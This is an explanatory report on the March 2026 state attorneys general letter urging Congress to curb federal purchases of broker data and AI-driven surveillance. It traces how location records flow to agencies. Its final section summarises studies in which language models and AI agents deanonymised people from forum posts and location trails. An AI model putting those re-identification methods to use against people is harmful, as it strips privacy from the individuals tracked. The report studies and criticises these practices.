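# The March 2026 letter from 17 state attorneys general on federal AI surveillance and purchased data

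## The letter of March 2026 and what it asks Congress to do

On 24 March 2026 the attorneys general of 17 US states asked Congress to stop federal agencies from using artificial intelligence (AI) for mass surveillance of Americans. Much of their letter concerns data that federal police and intelligence agencies buy from data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information. The agencies buy records such as the movements of mobile phones, which AI tools can search and connect to particular people. An agency generally needs only a contract to buy these records, but it would often need a judge's approval or some other legal process to force a company to hand them over. The attorneys general want Congress to ban many of these purchases. They make four other requests, on warrants, foreign intelligence powers, data that agencies collected unlawfully, and the brokers.

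### Who wrote the letter and who received it

The signers represent seven states in the West (New Mexico, California, Oregon, Washington, Nevada, Colorado and Hawaii), three in the Midwest (Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota) and seven in the East (Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Connecticut, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia). The letter is on the letterhead of the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026), and the signature of New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, comes first. *State AGs urge Congress to strengthen privacy protections from law enforcement* (2026), by the legal news service MLex, also names Torrez as the group's leader. Some secondary reports credit other states. Bastion Daily, for example, says William Tong of Connecticut organized the letter. Several of the offices probably added to the confusion by issuing press releases with their own attorney general in the headline.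 California's Rob Bonta is one of the 17 signers, but his office's release, *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* (California Attorney General, 2026), describes him as acting "alongside a coalition of 17 attorneys general", which suggests 18.

All 17 signers are Democrats, according to Stateside's *2026 Attorneys General* (2026), a state-by-state list from that April. The one doubtful case is Anne Lopez of Hawaii. Ballotpedia's *Attorney General (state executive office)* lists her as nonpartisan, but the Hawaii Attorney General's biography of her, *HI Attorney General Anne E. Lopez* (2023), lists her as a Democrat. Seven of the 24 Democrats on Stateside's list did not sign, including Letitia James of New York and Kris Mayes of Arizona.

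A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, separate from the US Attorney General, who runs the federal Department of Justice. Duties vary by state, but *What Attorneys General Do*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), lists the usual ones: advising state agencies and the legislature, representing the state in court, bringing civil suits, handling criminal appeals and some serious prosecutions, protecting consumers and proposing legislation. Attorneys general confront data brokers through their consumer protection work. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Governors appointed the signers from Hawaii and New Jersey, and the legislature chose the signer from Maine.

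The letter has no legal force. Attorneys general cannot introduce or vote on a federal bill, and the members of Congress who received the letter did not have to answer it. A state also cannot pass its own law limiting what the FBI may buy, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. Some states restrict the data brokers that do business with their residents, but a rule for federal agencies has to come from Congress or the federal courts.

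A letter can add political weight. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) recounts how state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties campaigned against an effort to block state AI laws before the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in 2025. It is hard to know how much the attorneys general contributed, because with a margin that wide, many senators probably needed little persuading. When the idea returned later that year, attorneys general from 36 states and other jurisdictions signed the letter described in NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. The surveillance letter had fewer than half as many signers, all from the party that controlled neither chamber of Congress.

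The letter went to the chair and the senior minority member of two congressional committees. For the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, these were Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat. For the House Oversight Committee, they were Representatives James Comer and Robert Garcia.

### Data brokers, warrants and the "loophole"

Most people never deal with a data broker directly. The business behind a website or phone app records the pages they visit, their purchases, their location or facts about their health. It may then sell these records to other companies, which combine them with records from elsewhere into a profile. *Illinois Attorney General warns privacy may be at risk* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026), a television report on the letter, gives examples of what brokers trade in: where people go on vacation, where their phones are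 while they sleep, what they search for online and which way they lean politically.

Investigators need legal process to get such records from a company that will not hand them over voluntarily. The two main kinds, warrants and subpoenas, have very different requirements. A warrant is a judge's order permitting a search. To get one, investigators must show probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must name what they may search. A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony. Grand juries and many agencies can issue one, usually without a judge's prior approval and without probable cause. The records normally need only be relevant to an inquiry, although the recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand.

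An agency that buys the records from a willing seller avoids both. Critics call this the data broker loophole. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has campaigned against the practice, said on 16 April that the government would need a warrant to compel companies to hand over the information, but that the FBI, the immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can buy it from brokers with almost no oversight (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, 2026). The term "loophole" implies that the purchases are improper, but Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has defended the FBI's purchases as fair game, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

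Critics also define the loophole differently. Wyden describes it as the purchase of data that would otherwise need a warrant. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, includes data that would need "a warrant or subpoena". The attorneys general go further and include any purchase that lets an agency avoid a legal safeguard, such as the public notice and privacy planning that federal law sometimes requires before an agency assembles a database. If Congress banned only the purchase of data that would otherwise need a warrant, agencies could still buy data that they could obtain with a subpoena, and courts would have to decide which data requires a warrant.

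### The five demands

In the body of the letter the attorneys general describe purchases of airline and phone location records and argue that the existing privacy statutes are too old and too weak to control them. They did not investigate the purchases themselves. Their account relies on press reports, contracting notices, testimony to Congress and an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. They then ask for legislation that would, "among other things", do the following:

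1. Prohibit the federal government from buying Americans' sensitive personal data, geolocation information or web browsing history from data brokers. Geolocation information here includes records tied to vehicles and to advertising IDs, the resettable codes by which apps and advertisers recognize a phone.
2. Require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before acquiring or searching Americans' browsing data, search queries and location information, and before using AI to identify the people whom a set of data describes.
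3. Ensure that federal intelligence agencies cannot exploit gaps in foreign surveillance law to carry out surveillance at home.
4. Require federal agencies to delete data that they collected unlawfully about private individuals, together with algorithms "trained or used to make high stakes decisions" with that data.
5. Regulate data brokers, within reason, so that they are more open about how they collect, keep, analyze, sell and disclose data, and so that consumers have more control over it. These federal rules should not preempt, that is displace, stronger state laws.

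The purchase ban and the warrant requirement overlap, but each would cover conduct that the other does not. As the attorneys general word it, the ban covers every part of the federal government, including the military and the intelligence agencies, and has no exception for an agency that gets a judge's approval first. The warrant requirement covers only law enforcement, but it would apply to location data from any source, and to searching the data as well as acquiring it. An agency that already held a large store of location records would therefore need a warrant to search them for an American. The AI clause would also require an agency to get a judge's permission before using AI to identify people in records labeled only with codes, even if it held those records lawfully.

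Several of the press releases describe a milder proposal than the one in the letter. The first item in the summaries from California, Illinois and Maryland is a ban on buying data "that would otherwise require a warrant to obtain". The letter has no such condition, so it would bar purchases of browsing history whether or not a court thinks a warrant is necessary to demand it. The summaries' lists of reforms also omit the AI clause and the regulation of brokers, although Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Close Loophole* (2026) and the other two releases do mention national standards for brokers in their opening paragraphs.

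The grammar of the deletion demand leaves it unclear whether agencies would have to destroy every algorithm trained on unlawful data or only those that help make high-stakes decisions, a phrase the attorneys general do not define. The word "unlawfully" may also limit the demand. The attorneys general mainly object that agencies can buy this data without breaking the law, or at least without clearly breaking it. A duty to delete unlawful data might therefore leave most of the purchased records in place unless Congress also changed the rules on purchases and applied the change to data agencies already hold.

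Just before the list, the attorneys general make a broader request. They write that Congress must stop federal agencies from procuring, creating or implementing mass domestic surveillance "until we have controls in place". This pause would cover systems that agencies build as well as data that they buy. It is also the vaguest part of the letter, because the attorneys general define neither mass surveillance nor the controls that would end the pause. An agency could therefore reply that its own purchases are targeted and fall outside the request.

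All of these demands apply to federal agencies or private brokers. None would stop state or local police from buying the same data, even though the signers are the chief legal officers of their states and can propose state legislation. Montana went further in 2025, when its legislature unanimously approved SB 282 to close this loophole for the state's own agencies. Montana's attorney general, a Republican, is not among the signers.

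### Why the letter came in March 2026

Twelve days earlier, on 12 March, members of both parties had introduced a bill on the subject in Congress, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (GSRA). Wyden introduced the Senate version with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and two Republicans, Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis, and Davidson introduced the House version with three Democrats. According to the sponsors' summary in *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), the bill would ban buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant. Only Democrats signed the letter, but the cause had Republican support in Congress.

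The attorneys general write that the GSRA "could begin to align our laws with contemporary technological capabilities" if Congress also regulates private data collection and data brokers. But the committees they wrote to did not have the bill. The Senate had referred its version, S. 4082, to the Judiciary Committee. The House had referred H.R. 7901 to its own Judiciary Committee and to the Intelligence Committee, as the U.S. Congress record for that version shows. Paul and Comer could still hold hearings and demand documents from the agencies, and the letter welcomes recent congressional demands for information.

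On 18 March the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys location data. The attorneys general cite that testimony in their letter. The day after Patel testified, 133 organizations wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, brought the coalition together, according to Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026). The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the teachers' union AFT and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI.

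In their letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), the groups asked Congress to refuse any renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that did not also close the data broker loophole. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and it was due to expire on 20 April. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote within days on renewing it without changes. The groups conceded that the rules on purchases belong mostly to another statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, but argued that the two laws are closely intertwined. The tactical reason for linking them is that a privacy bill on its own can sit in committee for years, whereas many members of Congress felt they had to renew Section 702.

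The groups had sought this change during the previous renewal debate, which ended in 2024. The House passed a separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, and the Senate voted on the same reform as an amendment, but the renewal became law without it. In 2026 the groups added an argument about AI, citing a New York Times report that the Department of Defense was requiring AI companies to let it use their systems to collect and analyze "commercial bulk data on Americans", including location and browsing records. They also cited a YouGov poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to get warrants before buying such data. The exact figure deserves some caution because Demand Progress' sister organization published the poll, and both organizations campaign for the change.

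The two March letters share a complaint but differ in their demands. The 133 groups wanted agencies to get a court's approval before buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to seize, which would still allow some purchases. The attorneys general wanted a flat ban on buying the most sensitive kinds. They never mention Section 702 or its expiry date, although their demand about foreign surveillance plainly bears on it. Section 702 outlasted the April deadline but expired on 12 June after Congress failed to act, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. On 19 August the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that had signed the 19 March letter, announced that it had joined another coalition letter, again asking congressional leaders to close the data broker loophole (EPIC, 2026).

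## How federal agencies buy personal data

Federal agencies seldom get phone location records directly from the app that collected them. The records usually pass through several companies first, and each sale takes them further from what the phone's owner agreed to. Agencies also buy data unrelated to phones. *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives airline passenger records, insurance claims and medical bills as examples.

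### The path of a location record

Suppose a woman opens a free weather app at 8:15 on her way to work, and she has allowed it to use her location for the forecast. A record of where she was can then leave her phone through software inside the app or through an advertising auction. *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes both routes.

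App makers often build in ready-made code from other companies, called a software development kit (SDK). The code may show ads, measure how people use the app or add a feature, and some app makers include it simply to sell user data. An SDK may be able to access everything the app can, which may include nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices and the sensor that registers how someone is holding the phone. The company behind the code, which the user did not choose and may never have heard of, can then hold a copy of the user's data.

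The auction takes place when the app has space for an ad. In less than a second, an automated system offers the space to dozens or hundreds of marketing firms and sends them data about the person who will see the ad. Only one firm wins, but all of them receive the data. Surveillance companies can buy this data from brokers or join the auctions and collect it themselves. According to Christl and colleagues, the auctions broadcast an average European's data a few hundred times a day.

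Each record collected from a phone typically contains an advertising ID, a time, a location, the name of the app and phone details such as the language and operating system. Data from ad auctions can also include the user's age, gender, interests and purchases. The record usually doesn't include a name, so companies call it anonymous or, more accurately, pseudonymized, meaning a code replaces the name. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has rejected the word "anonymous" for advertising IDs because many businesses regularly link them to names, addresses and phone numbers.

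The woman has seen a message asking whether the weather app may use her location, and she may also have accepted a privacy policy. In the letter from the New Mexico Department of Justice, the attorneys general complain that such policies are often vague and hard to understand, and that an opt-out can mislead people because the company may have other data practices that it does not affect. Permission settings make some difference. Apple's rule that apps must ask before tracking people has reduced the supply of location data, while Google's changes to Android have reduced it much less. Data collectors responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. When brokers cannot get exact coordinates, they estimate the user's city from the phone's internet address.

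The record often goes next to an aggregator, a broker that merges data from many sources. If the weather app reports the woman's phone at 8:15 and a game reports it at noon, both records carry the same advertising ID, so the aggregator can join them into a trail. Ankney's *Data Mining* recounts a Wall Street Journal investigation of one aggregator, Near Intelligence. It bought data from brokers that normally sold to advertisers and sold it to government contractors, who passed it to military and intelligence agencies. The company claimed to have data on more than a billion phones and other devices. Another company said it collected data from 40 million phones through its own code in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps and family safety apps. The US military bought that data through yet another firm.

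By now the woman has no relationship with the company that holds her data and would have trouble finding out that the company exists. The data may also be wrong, since much of what advertisers trade is inaccurate, especially location. Christl and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance, because an agency only needs the target's device to be somewhere in the data. That is true if investigators want to follow one known phone and can check what they find. Errors matter more when they search for every phone near a crime scene, because a wrong coordinate can make a suspect of someone who was a mile away.

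A surveillance vendor then builds a search tool on top of the data. The best documented example is Webloc, which the Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced in 2020. Penlink, of Lincoln, Nebraska, has sold it since the two firms merged in 2023. In a leaked 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police, a reseller offered location records from up to 500 million devices worldwide. Webloc's data was updated every four to 24 hours, according to technical documents from that year, and included three years of past records, according to a 2023 US contract document.

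An analyst using Webloc can draw a boundary on a map and list the devices that were inside it. The analyst can also search for devices that visited two chosen places, follow one device over time, or set an alert for new devices entering an area. A heat map shows where a device usually is by day and by night. The reseller told the Salvadoran police that they could safely deduce a person's home and workplace from this map. A few days of records would probably be enough to do this for the woman with the weather app.

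Penlink told the Citizen Lab that its suppliers obtain users' consent through the code in their apps, filter out sensitive places, and meet the FTC's requirements, according to *Penlink 的廣告定位監控系統 Webloc 與各國客戶* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the research by the site anoni.net. The researchers could not verify that anyone had consented, and they could not identify Penlink's suppliers despite spending considerable resources trying. A person who tapped "allow" to get a weather forecast is unlikely to be able to identify them either, and may well not have understood that she was also agreeing to police searches.

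Finally, a federal agency buys a license and its agents log in. The agency does not necessarily take a copy of the whole database, although Webloc's 2021 specifications included a way to export records. An immigration officer can now use the location the woman gave to a weather app to look up where she sleeps, and nothing in the process alerts her to the search.

### What the data costs

Raw data can be very cheap. In a 2023 study, Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University bought information about active-duty members of the US military, their families and veterans for as little as $0.12 per record. At that rate, a list of 100,000 people would cost $12,000. The records included details of health, finances and religion, so the per-record price is only a rough guide to the price of location data. The attorneys general cite the study as evidence of a danger to national security, because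 a hostile buyer could use such personal details for blackmail.

Search tools cost more. The Texas Department of Public Safety paid $198,000 for a year of Webloc and two other Cobwebs products in 2021. In 2024 it signed a five-year, $5.3 million contract for 230 people to use Tangles, Penlink's tool for searching social media and the web. That is about $4,600 per user per year, far less than it costs to have officers follow people, so cost now hardly limits how many people the police can watch.

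### Airline tickets

Until 2025, federal agencies could search Americans' air travel records through the Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC), a data broker owned by the major US airlines. The attorneys general name the Department of Homeland Security and its Transportation Security Administration, the FBI, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the Securities and Exchange Commission as buyers. Their letter does not give the contract values.

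ARC's Travel Intelligence Program gave these agencies access to five billion ticketing records. Agents could search for a particular person and see that person's bookings, travel companions and credit card information. Airline tickets carry passengers' names, so agents did not have to work out who was behind an advertising ID. Travelers could not have avoided the program by changing their phone settings, because they have to give a name and a means of payment to buy a ticket. Few would expect that to put their trip into a database for the police.

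ARC shut the program down after press reports and pressure from members of Congress. No court ruled against it and Congress did not ban it, so a similar program could start. On 6 March 2026 the Secret Service published a request for information about a tool to search airline travel records. The agency asked whether a company had, or could build, an online tool that would act as "a banking agency between airlines and travel agencies", and mentioned Orbitz, Expedia and Travelocity. The description closely resembles ARC's ordinary business of settling payments between airlines and travel agencies.

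The attorneys general warn that such a tool would give the Secret Service the same surveillance powers that had caused alarm the year before. That seems right if the agency buys one, but the letter does not report a purchase. It describes a request for information and the agency's answers to companies' questions. Agencies use these requests to learn what is on the market, and many never lead to a contract.

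### Location data at Homeland Security

Since at least 2017, DHS has bought location data that brokers gathered from digital marketing, according to the letter. The public learned of it in February 2020, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports immigrants, was using such data to track people. ICE had bought access from a marketing firm, which got the data from ordinary apps, such as those for games and weather.

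In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law in how they bought location data. ICE said it stopped using the data late that year. In September 2025 it bought licenses for Webloc and Tangles without inviting competing bids. The licenses were for the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigations branch, to support investigations of cross-border crime.

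Christl and colleagues searched contract databases and documents from public records requests for federal purchases of these products. The table lists the purchases they found, with a dash where they give no value.

| Federal buyer | Product | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Intelligence | Webloc | 2021–2022 | – |
| Army Space and Missile Defense Command | Tangles and Webloc | 2022–2023 | – |
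| ICE | Tangles, very likely with Webloc | 2022–2023 | $225,060 |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs police | Tangles and Webloc | 2023–2025 | – |
| ICE | Cobwebs or Tangles licenses | 2023–2025 | $3.4 million |
| ICE | Tangles and Webloc | September 2025–September 2026 | Up to $2.3 million |

ICE's three contracts are worth up to $5.9 million in total, but it is unclear how much of that went to location data. The records for 2023 to 2025 do not show that ICE had Webloc in those years, so they do not contradict its statement that it had stopped. The evidence on the Bureau of Indian Affairs is also indirect. Its contract does not name Webloc, but it requires a system that can track phones through their advertising IDs and display their location history, as Webloc does.

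The attorneys general call both products location tracking systems, but the products use different data. Webloc relies on data from apps and advertising. Tangles mainly searches what people post on social media, forums and other websites. An investigator can enter a name, email address, phone number or username, find the person's accounts and study their posts, friends and interests. Tangles can also search for people by photograph, according to the leaked proposal to El Salvador. Christl and colleagues could not tell whether Tangles also includes data from brokers. If it does not, a ban on buying data from brokers could end ICE's access to Webloc but leave much of Tangles available to the agency.

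DHS used Tangles in 2020 to build files on people who took part in Portland's Black Lives Matter protests, according to an internal department report that Senator Wyden published. Penlink says police use its products to find kidnapped children, fight human and drug trafficking, and identify possible terrorist threats.

Public accounts of how police use Webloc come mostly from local departments. In Goliad County, Texas, the sheriff's office had a store receipt and was trying to identify the driver of a vehicle it suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. Sheriff Roy Boyd told the Texas Observer that an analyst used Webloc to look for phones that had been at both the store and an immigration checkpoint, and found six. Boyd did not say whether this led to an arrest. A police record of the incident does not mention Webloc but notes that an analyst from Homeland Security Investigations helped.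 At least five of the six phones belonged to people other than the driver.

In Tucson, Arizona, the police bought Tangles and Webloc for sex trafficking investigations with money from a state border security fund. They also used the products to investigate burglaries, robberies and the theft of several thousand dollars' worth of cigarettes. In the cigarette case, they looked for phones near a series of thefts and found an apartment where the same phones repeatedly went afterwards. The method succeeded there, but on a much smaller crime than the one that justified the purchase. The Tucson police also used the system to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates.

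### ICE's purchases later in 2026

ICE's latest known license for Webloc ran until September 2026. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 14 October 2026) still described Webloc as a tool that Penlink sells to ICE, which suggests that the agency kept its access.

Their article was about a larger plan, announced by DHS that day, to give Penlink another no-bid contract. It would be for a system that let ICE agents question an AI assistant in plain English about billions of communication records. The system would hold live wiretaps, call records, emails, financial records, web browsing history and data from seized phones. At least 500 agents would be able to use it at once. The contract would run for one year, with options for four more, and the notice listed no price. DHS gave other companies until 26 October to show that they could do the work.

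Investigators normally need legal process for wiretaps and much of the other material on this list, so most of the system's data falls outside the data broker loophole. The notice did not specify whether the system would include Webloc's data. If it did, an agent could use the same assistant to search a suspect's calls, intercepted under a court order, and the movements of everyone nearby, obtained with only a license. ICE wanted a log of every use of the assistant and would not allow its data or agents' questions to be used to train outside AI models.

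ICE was also buying from older and larger data companies. In August, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported on records indicating that the agency wanted to put LexisNexis data into a system made by Palantir, which builds software for combining and analyzing large datasets. In September, ICE gave a surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026). An earlier contract, from 2020, had been an important building block of DHS's current surveillance system. A coalition that included EPIC had previously urged Thomson Reuters to stop selling CLEAR, its people-search product, to federal law enforcement.

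These deals show that the loophole covers more than purchases of phone location data from obscure brokers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are well known to lawyers, and ICE can combine their data with records it already holds. A law that covered only location data would miss much of this trade. The attorneys general also want to ban purchases of "sensitive personal data", and that ban would cover more of the trade, depending on how Congress defined the phrase.

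Webloc also has customers outside the United States. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) reported on 12 November that a Bloomberg investigation had identified more customers. They include security agencies in Britain, Germany and Singapore, according to *Penlink 的廣告定位監控系統 Webloc 與各國客戶*.

### What the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency said

At the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, Wyden asked Kash Patel whether the FBI would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the bureau "uses all tools" and buys "commercially available information", FedScoop (2026) reported. He said the purchases are consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and have "led to some valuable intelligence for us".

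Wyden asked Patel directly about location data, and Patel answered with a much broader term, commercially available information. Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, took the answer to mean that the FBI buys data it can use to track Americans, and the attorneys general read it similarly.

Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, had given the committee a different answer in March 2023. Wray said that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. It had bought some for a national security pilot project, he said, but the project had not been active for some time. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026), a strongly critical article, treats Wray's testimony as an admission that the bureau was buying as much location data as it could, and omits his main point that the purchases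 had stopped.

The FBI may have started buying location data from advertising again between the two hearings. It may also never have stopped buying other kinds of location data, which Wray's answer did not cover. The bureau's use of ARC's airline records, for instance, would not have made his answer false. Patel's reply does not settle the matter, but it makes clear that the FBI now defends buying such information as a regular practice, whereas Wray had described a past experiment.

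Lieutenant General James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), testified at the same hearing and, according to the attorneys general, confirmed that his agency also buys location data about Americans. They write that the FBI and the DIA both buy this data "for law enforcement purposes", a description that fits the FBI better than the DIA, which produces intelligence for the military. The DIA's practice was already public. In January 2021, the agency told Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant to use location data that it bought. Two former members of Congress, Holtzman and Udall (2021), cited that admission in an opinion article, *Is our government buying our data?*, which called for a federal investigation.

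### How the agencies defend the purchases

The agencies mainly argue that buying data is different from seizing it. The FBI holds that it needs no warrant to use data that a company is willing to sell. DHS has made a similar argument since the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to demand a long record of a phone's location from the phone company. DHS distinguishes the data it buys from such records. EPIC and its allies accused the department of "contorting itself" to make this distinction, because the purchased data can be just as revealing.

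Users of the data also stress that it contains no names. The Los Angeles Police Department, for example, described what it got from Webloc as "commercially available anonymized data". This argument is weak because most investigations would have little use for a location record that could never be linked to a name. The reseller in El Salvador told the police there that identifying the person behind a device was vital.

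Patel's other argument, that purchased data has produced valuable intelligence, is plausible, though harder to judge. A list of phones that were near several related crimes could give investigators a lead they would not otherwise have, as it did in Tucson. But the public cannot weigh that benefit without knowing how many searches the FBI makes, how many help, and how often a warrant or subpoena would have produced the same information. Techdirt objects that usefulness cannot make a search lawful. Usefulness still matters to what Congress should do, because the ban the attorneys general want would take away this source of leads even where a judge would have approved the search.

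### What the agencies have not disclosed

Most of what the public knows about these purchases comes from journalists, leaks, contract databases and public records requests. A contract may show a product's name, its price and how long the agency can use it, but little about how agents use it. The Los Angeles police, unusually, published the number of queries they made in their Cobwebs system, which rose from 136 in 2022 to 1,319 in 2023.

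In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, released a partly declassified report by a group of its senior advisers. They found that the agencies were acquiring more and more commercial data but did not know how much they had, what types it included or what they were doing with it (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). The advisers recommended that the agencies catalog what they acquire, as far as feasible, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

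ODNI followed in May 2024 with common rules that required the agencies to have procedures for protecting purchased data that can easily identify Americans (Nextgov, *Spy agencies must craft safeguards for using sensitive commercial data, ODNI says*, 2024). A year later, The Intercept (2025) reported that ODNI was planning a single portal where the agencies could get commercial data, including location data from mobile ads. The portal might make purchases easier to track, but it would also make the data easier to use.

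In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on how the intelligence agencies acquire commercial data. It includes statistics on how much sensitive data they buy, some of the ways they use it and some of what they spend. Sherman (2026), who also led the Duke study, argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report widened a gap in transparency, because federal law enforcement agencies do not give the public a comparable account. He wants Congress to require one.

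The gap affects several of the purchases described above. ICE's criminal investigators are not part of the intelligence community, and the FBI is only partly in it, because it both gathers intelligence and investigates ordinary crimes. A report on intelligence purchases could therefore leave out data that the FBI bought for a criminal case. Patel also did not say in his testimony which brokers the FBI uses, what it pays them or how many Americans are in the data.

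In March 2026, 72 senators and representatives called for an investigation into purchases of location data by ICE and other agencies. Some information about data sales now comes from the brokers themselves, which California requires to register with the state. In the 2026 registry, dozens of brokers reported that they had sold personal data to, or shared it with, the federal government, law enforcement or foreign adversaries in the past year, according to The Capitol Forum's *Privacy Policy* (2026).

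## How AI identifies and profiles people from purchased records

The attorneys general write that re-identification, or working out which person a code in a record stands for, is "an increasingly easy task, particularly with the sophistication of AI tools". The New Mexico Department of Justice letter supports that sentence with a newspaper investigation from 2018 and a law journal article from 2017. Both predate the AI systems that worry the attorneys general, so they are better evidence that re-identification was already possible than that AI has made it easier. Researchers published stronger evidence in 2026, some of it before the letter went out.

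AI can help an agency link purchased records from different sources, identify a device's user, infer traits such as religion or health, and answer plain-language questions about all the data at once. Agencies could do much of this before large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they needed more analysts and better-organized data.

### Linking records

Linking means deciding that two records concern the same person. It is easiest when both contain the same phone number or advertising ID. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, reports that ICE has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government and commercial records in this way and find unknown connections between people and organizations. With older tools, analysts first had to sort the information into categories such as name and phone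 number. A language model can read reports, transcripts and posts as they are. It can also suggest, based on what was written, that two accounts belong to the same person even if they share no identifier.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify the people behind accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They found users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and removed the links and names from their accounts. They then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. Their system summarized each account and picked the 100 most similar to each profile. One language model then chose the best candidate, and a stronger model checked the choice.

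Precision is the share of such a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the people it was looking for that it correctly finds. When Lermen and colleagues set their system to answer only if it was confident enough to reach 99 percent precision, its recall was 45.1 percent. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, had a recall of 0.1 percent. Being among more accounts gave people only modest protection. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 accounts to 55 percent with 89,000.

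The test was easier than real life in some ways, because every profile had a matching account to find and people who link to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying to hide. The system needed text, which a list of coordinates does not contain, so the result is more relevant to the social media posts that ICE can search with Tangles than to the phone locations in Webloc.

### From a phone's movements to a name

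Location records can identify people without any text. In a 2013 study of phone records from 1.5 million people, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports that a later study of country-scale data put the figure at up to 93 percent.

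Singling someone out means that only one trail in the data fits the four points, so an analyst who already knows four places a woman has been can pick out her trail and see where else she went. The trail itself does not include her name, so an analyst without that knowledge needs other information to identify her.

A person's home and workplace are often enough to link an advertising ID to a name. Suppose the woman with the weather app works at a dental clinic. Her records carry only an advertising ID, but they show her phone at one house most nights and at the clinic on weekdays. Address records list two adults at the house, and the clinic's website names one of them as a hygienist. The analyst can now attach a probable name to every other location in her records, including visits to a doctor or a friend.

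The method can fail at several points. If she lived in a block of 80 apartments, her address might match 150 names, and two of those people might work at the clinic. The analyst might also misidentify her home. In data on residents of Shenzhen, China, used in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), the neighborhood where a person's device appeared most often matched the recorded home neighborhood for only 71.4 percent of people. Counting only nighttime records would probably identify more homes correctly, but a recorded address can be out of date.

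In 2007, John Krumm tried to identify 172 drivers from two weeks of their GPS data. He estimated where each driver lived and looked up the address in a free online directory, which gave him the right name for about 5 percent of the drivers. The software that turned coordinates into addresses was poor, and the directory had no listing for 43 percent of the drivers' addresses.

For this task, Thees and colleagues used AI agents, language models that can search the web and carry out a series of steps on their own. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and, for those who had one, workplace. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's commercial model Claude, first divided the map into cells of roughly 111 by 76 meters and found the ones with the most records at night and during working hours. They then converted these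 locations into addresses, checked an official register to see whether the home was a house or an apartment building, and searched public directories, employers' websites and social media for a person who matched both locations.

The agents named 19 people and got 18 right, a precision of 94.7 percent. The researchers had determined by hand that 25 participants could be named from public sources, so recall was 72 percent. Across all 43 participants, recall was 42 percent. In two of the seven misses, the agents found the right household but could not choose between its members. In two others, they found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence. The average search took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

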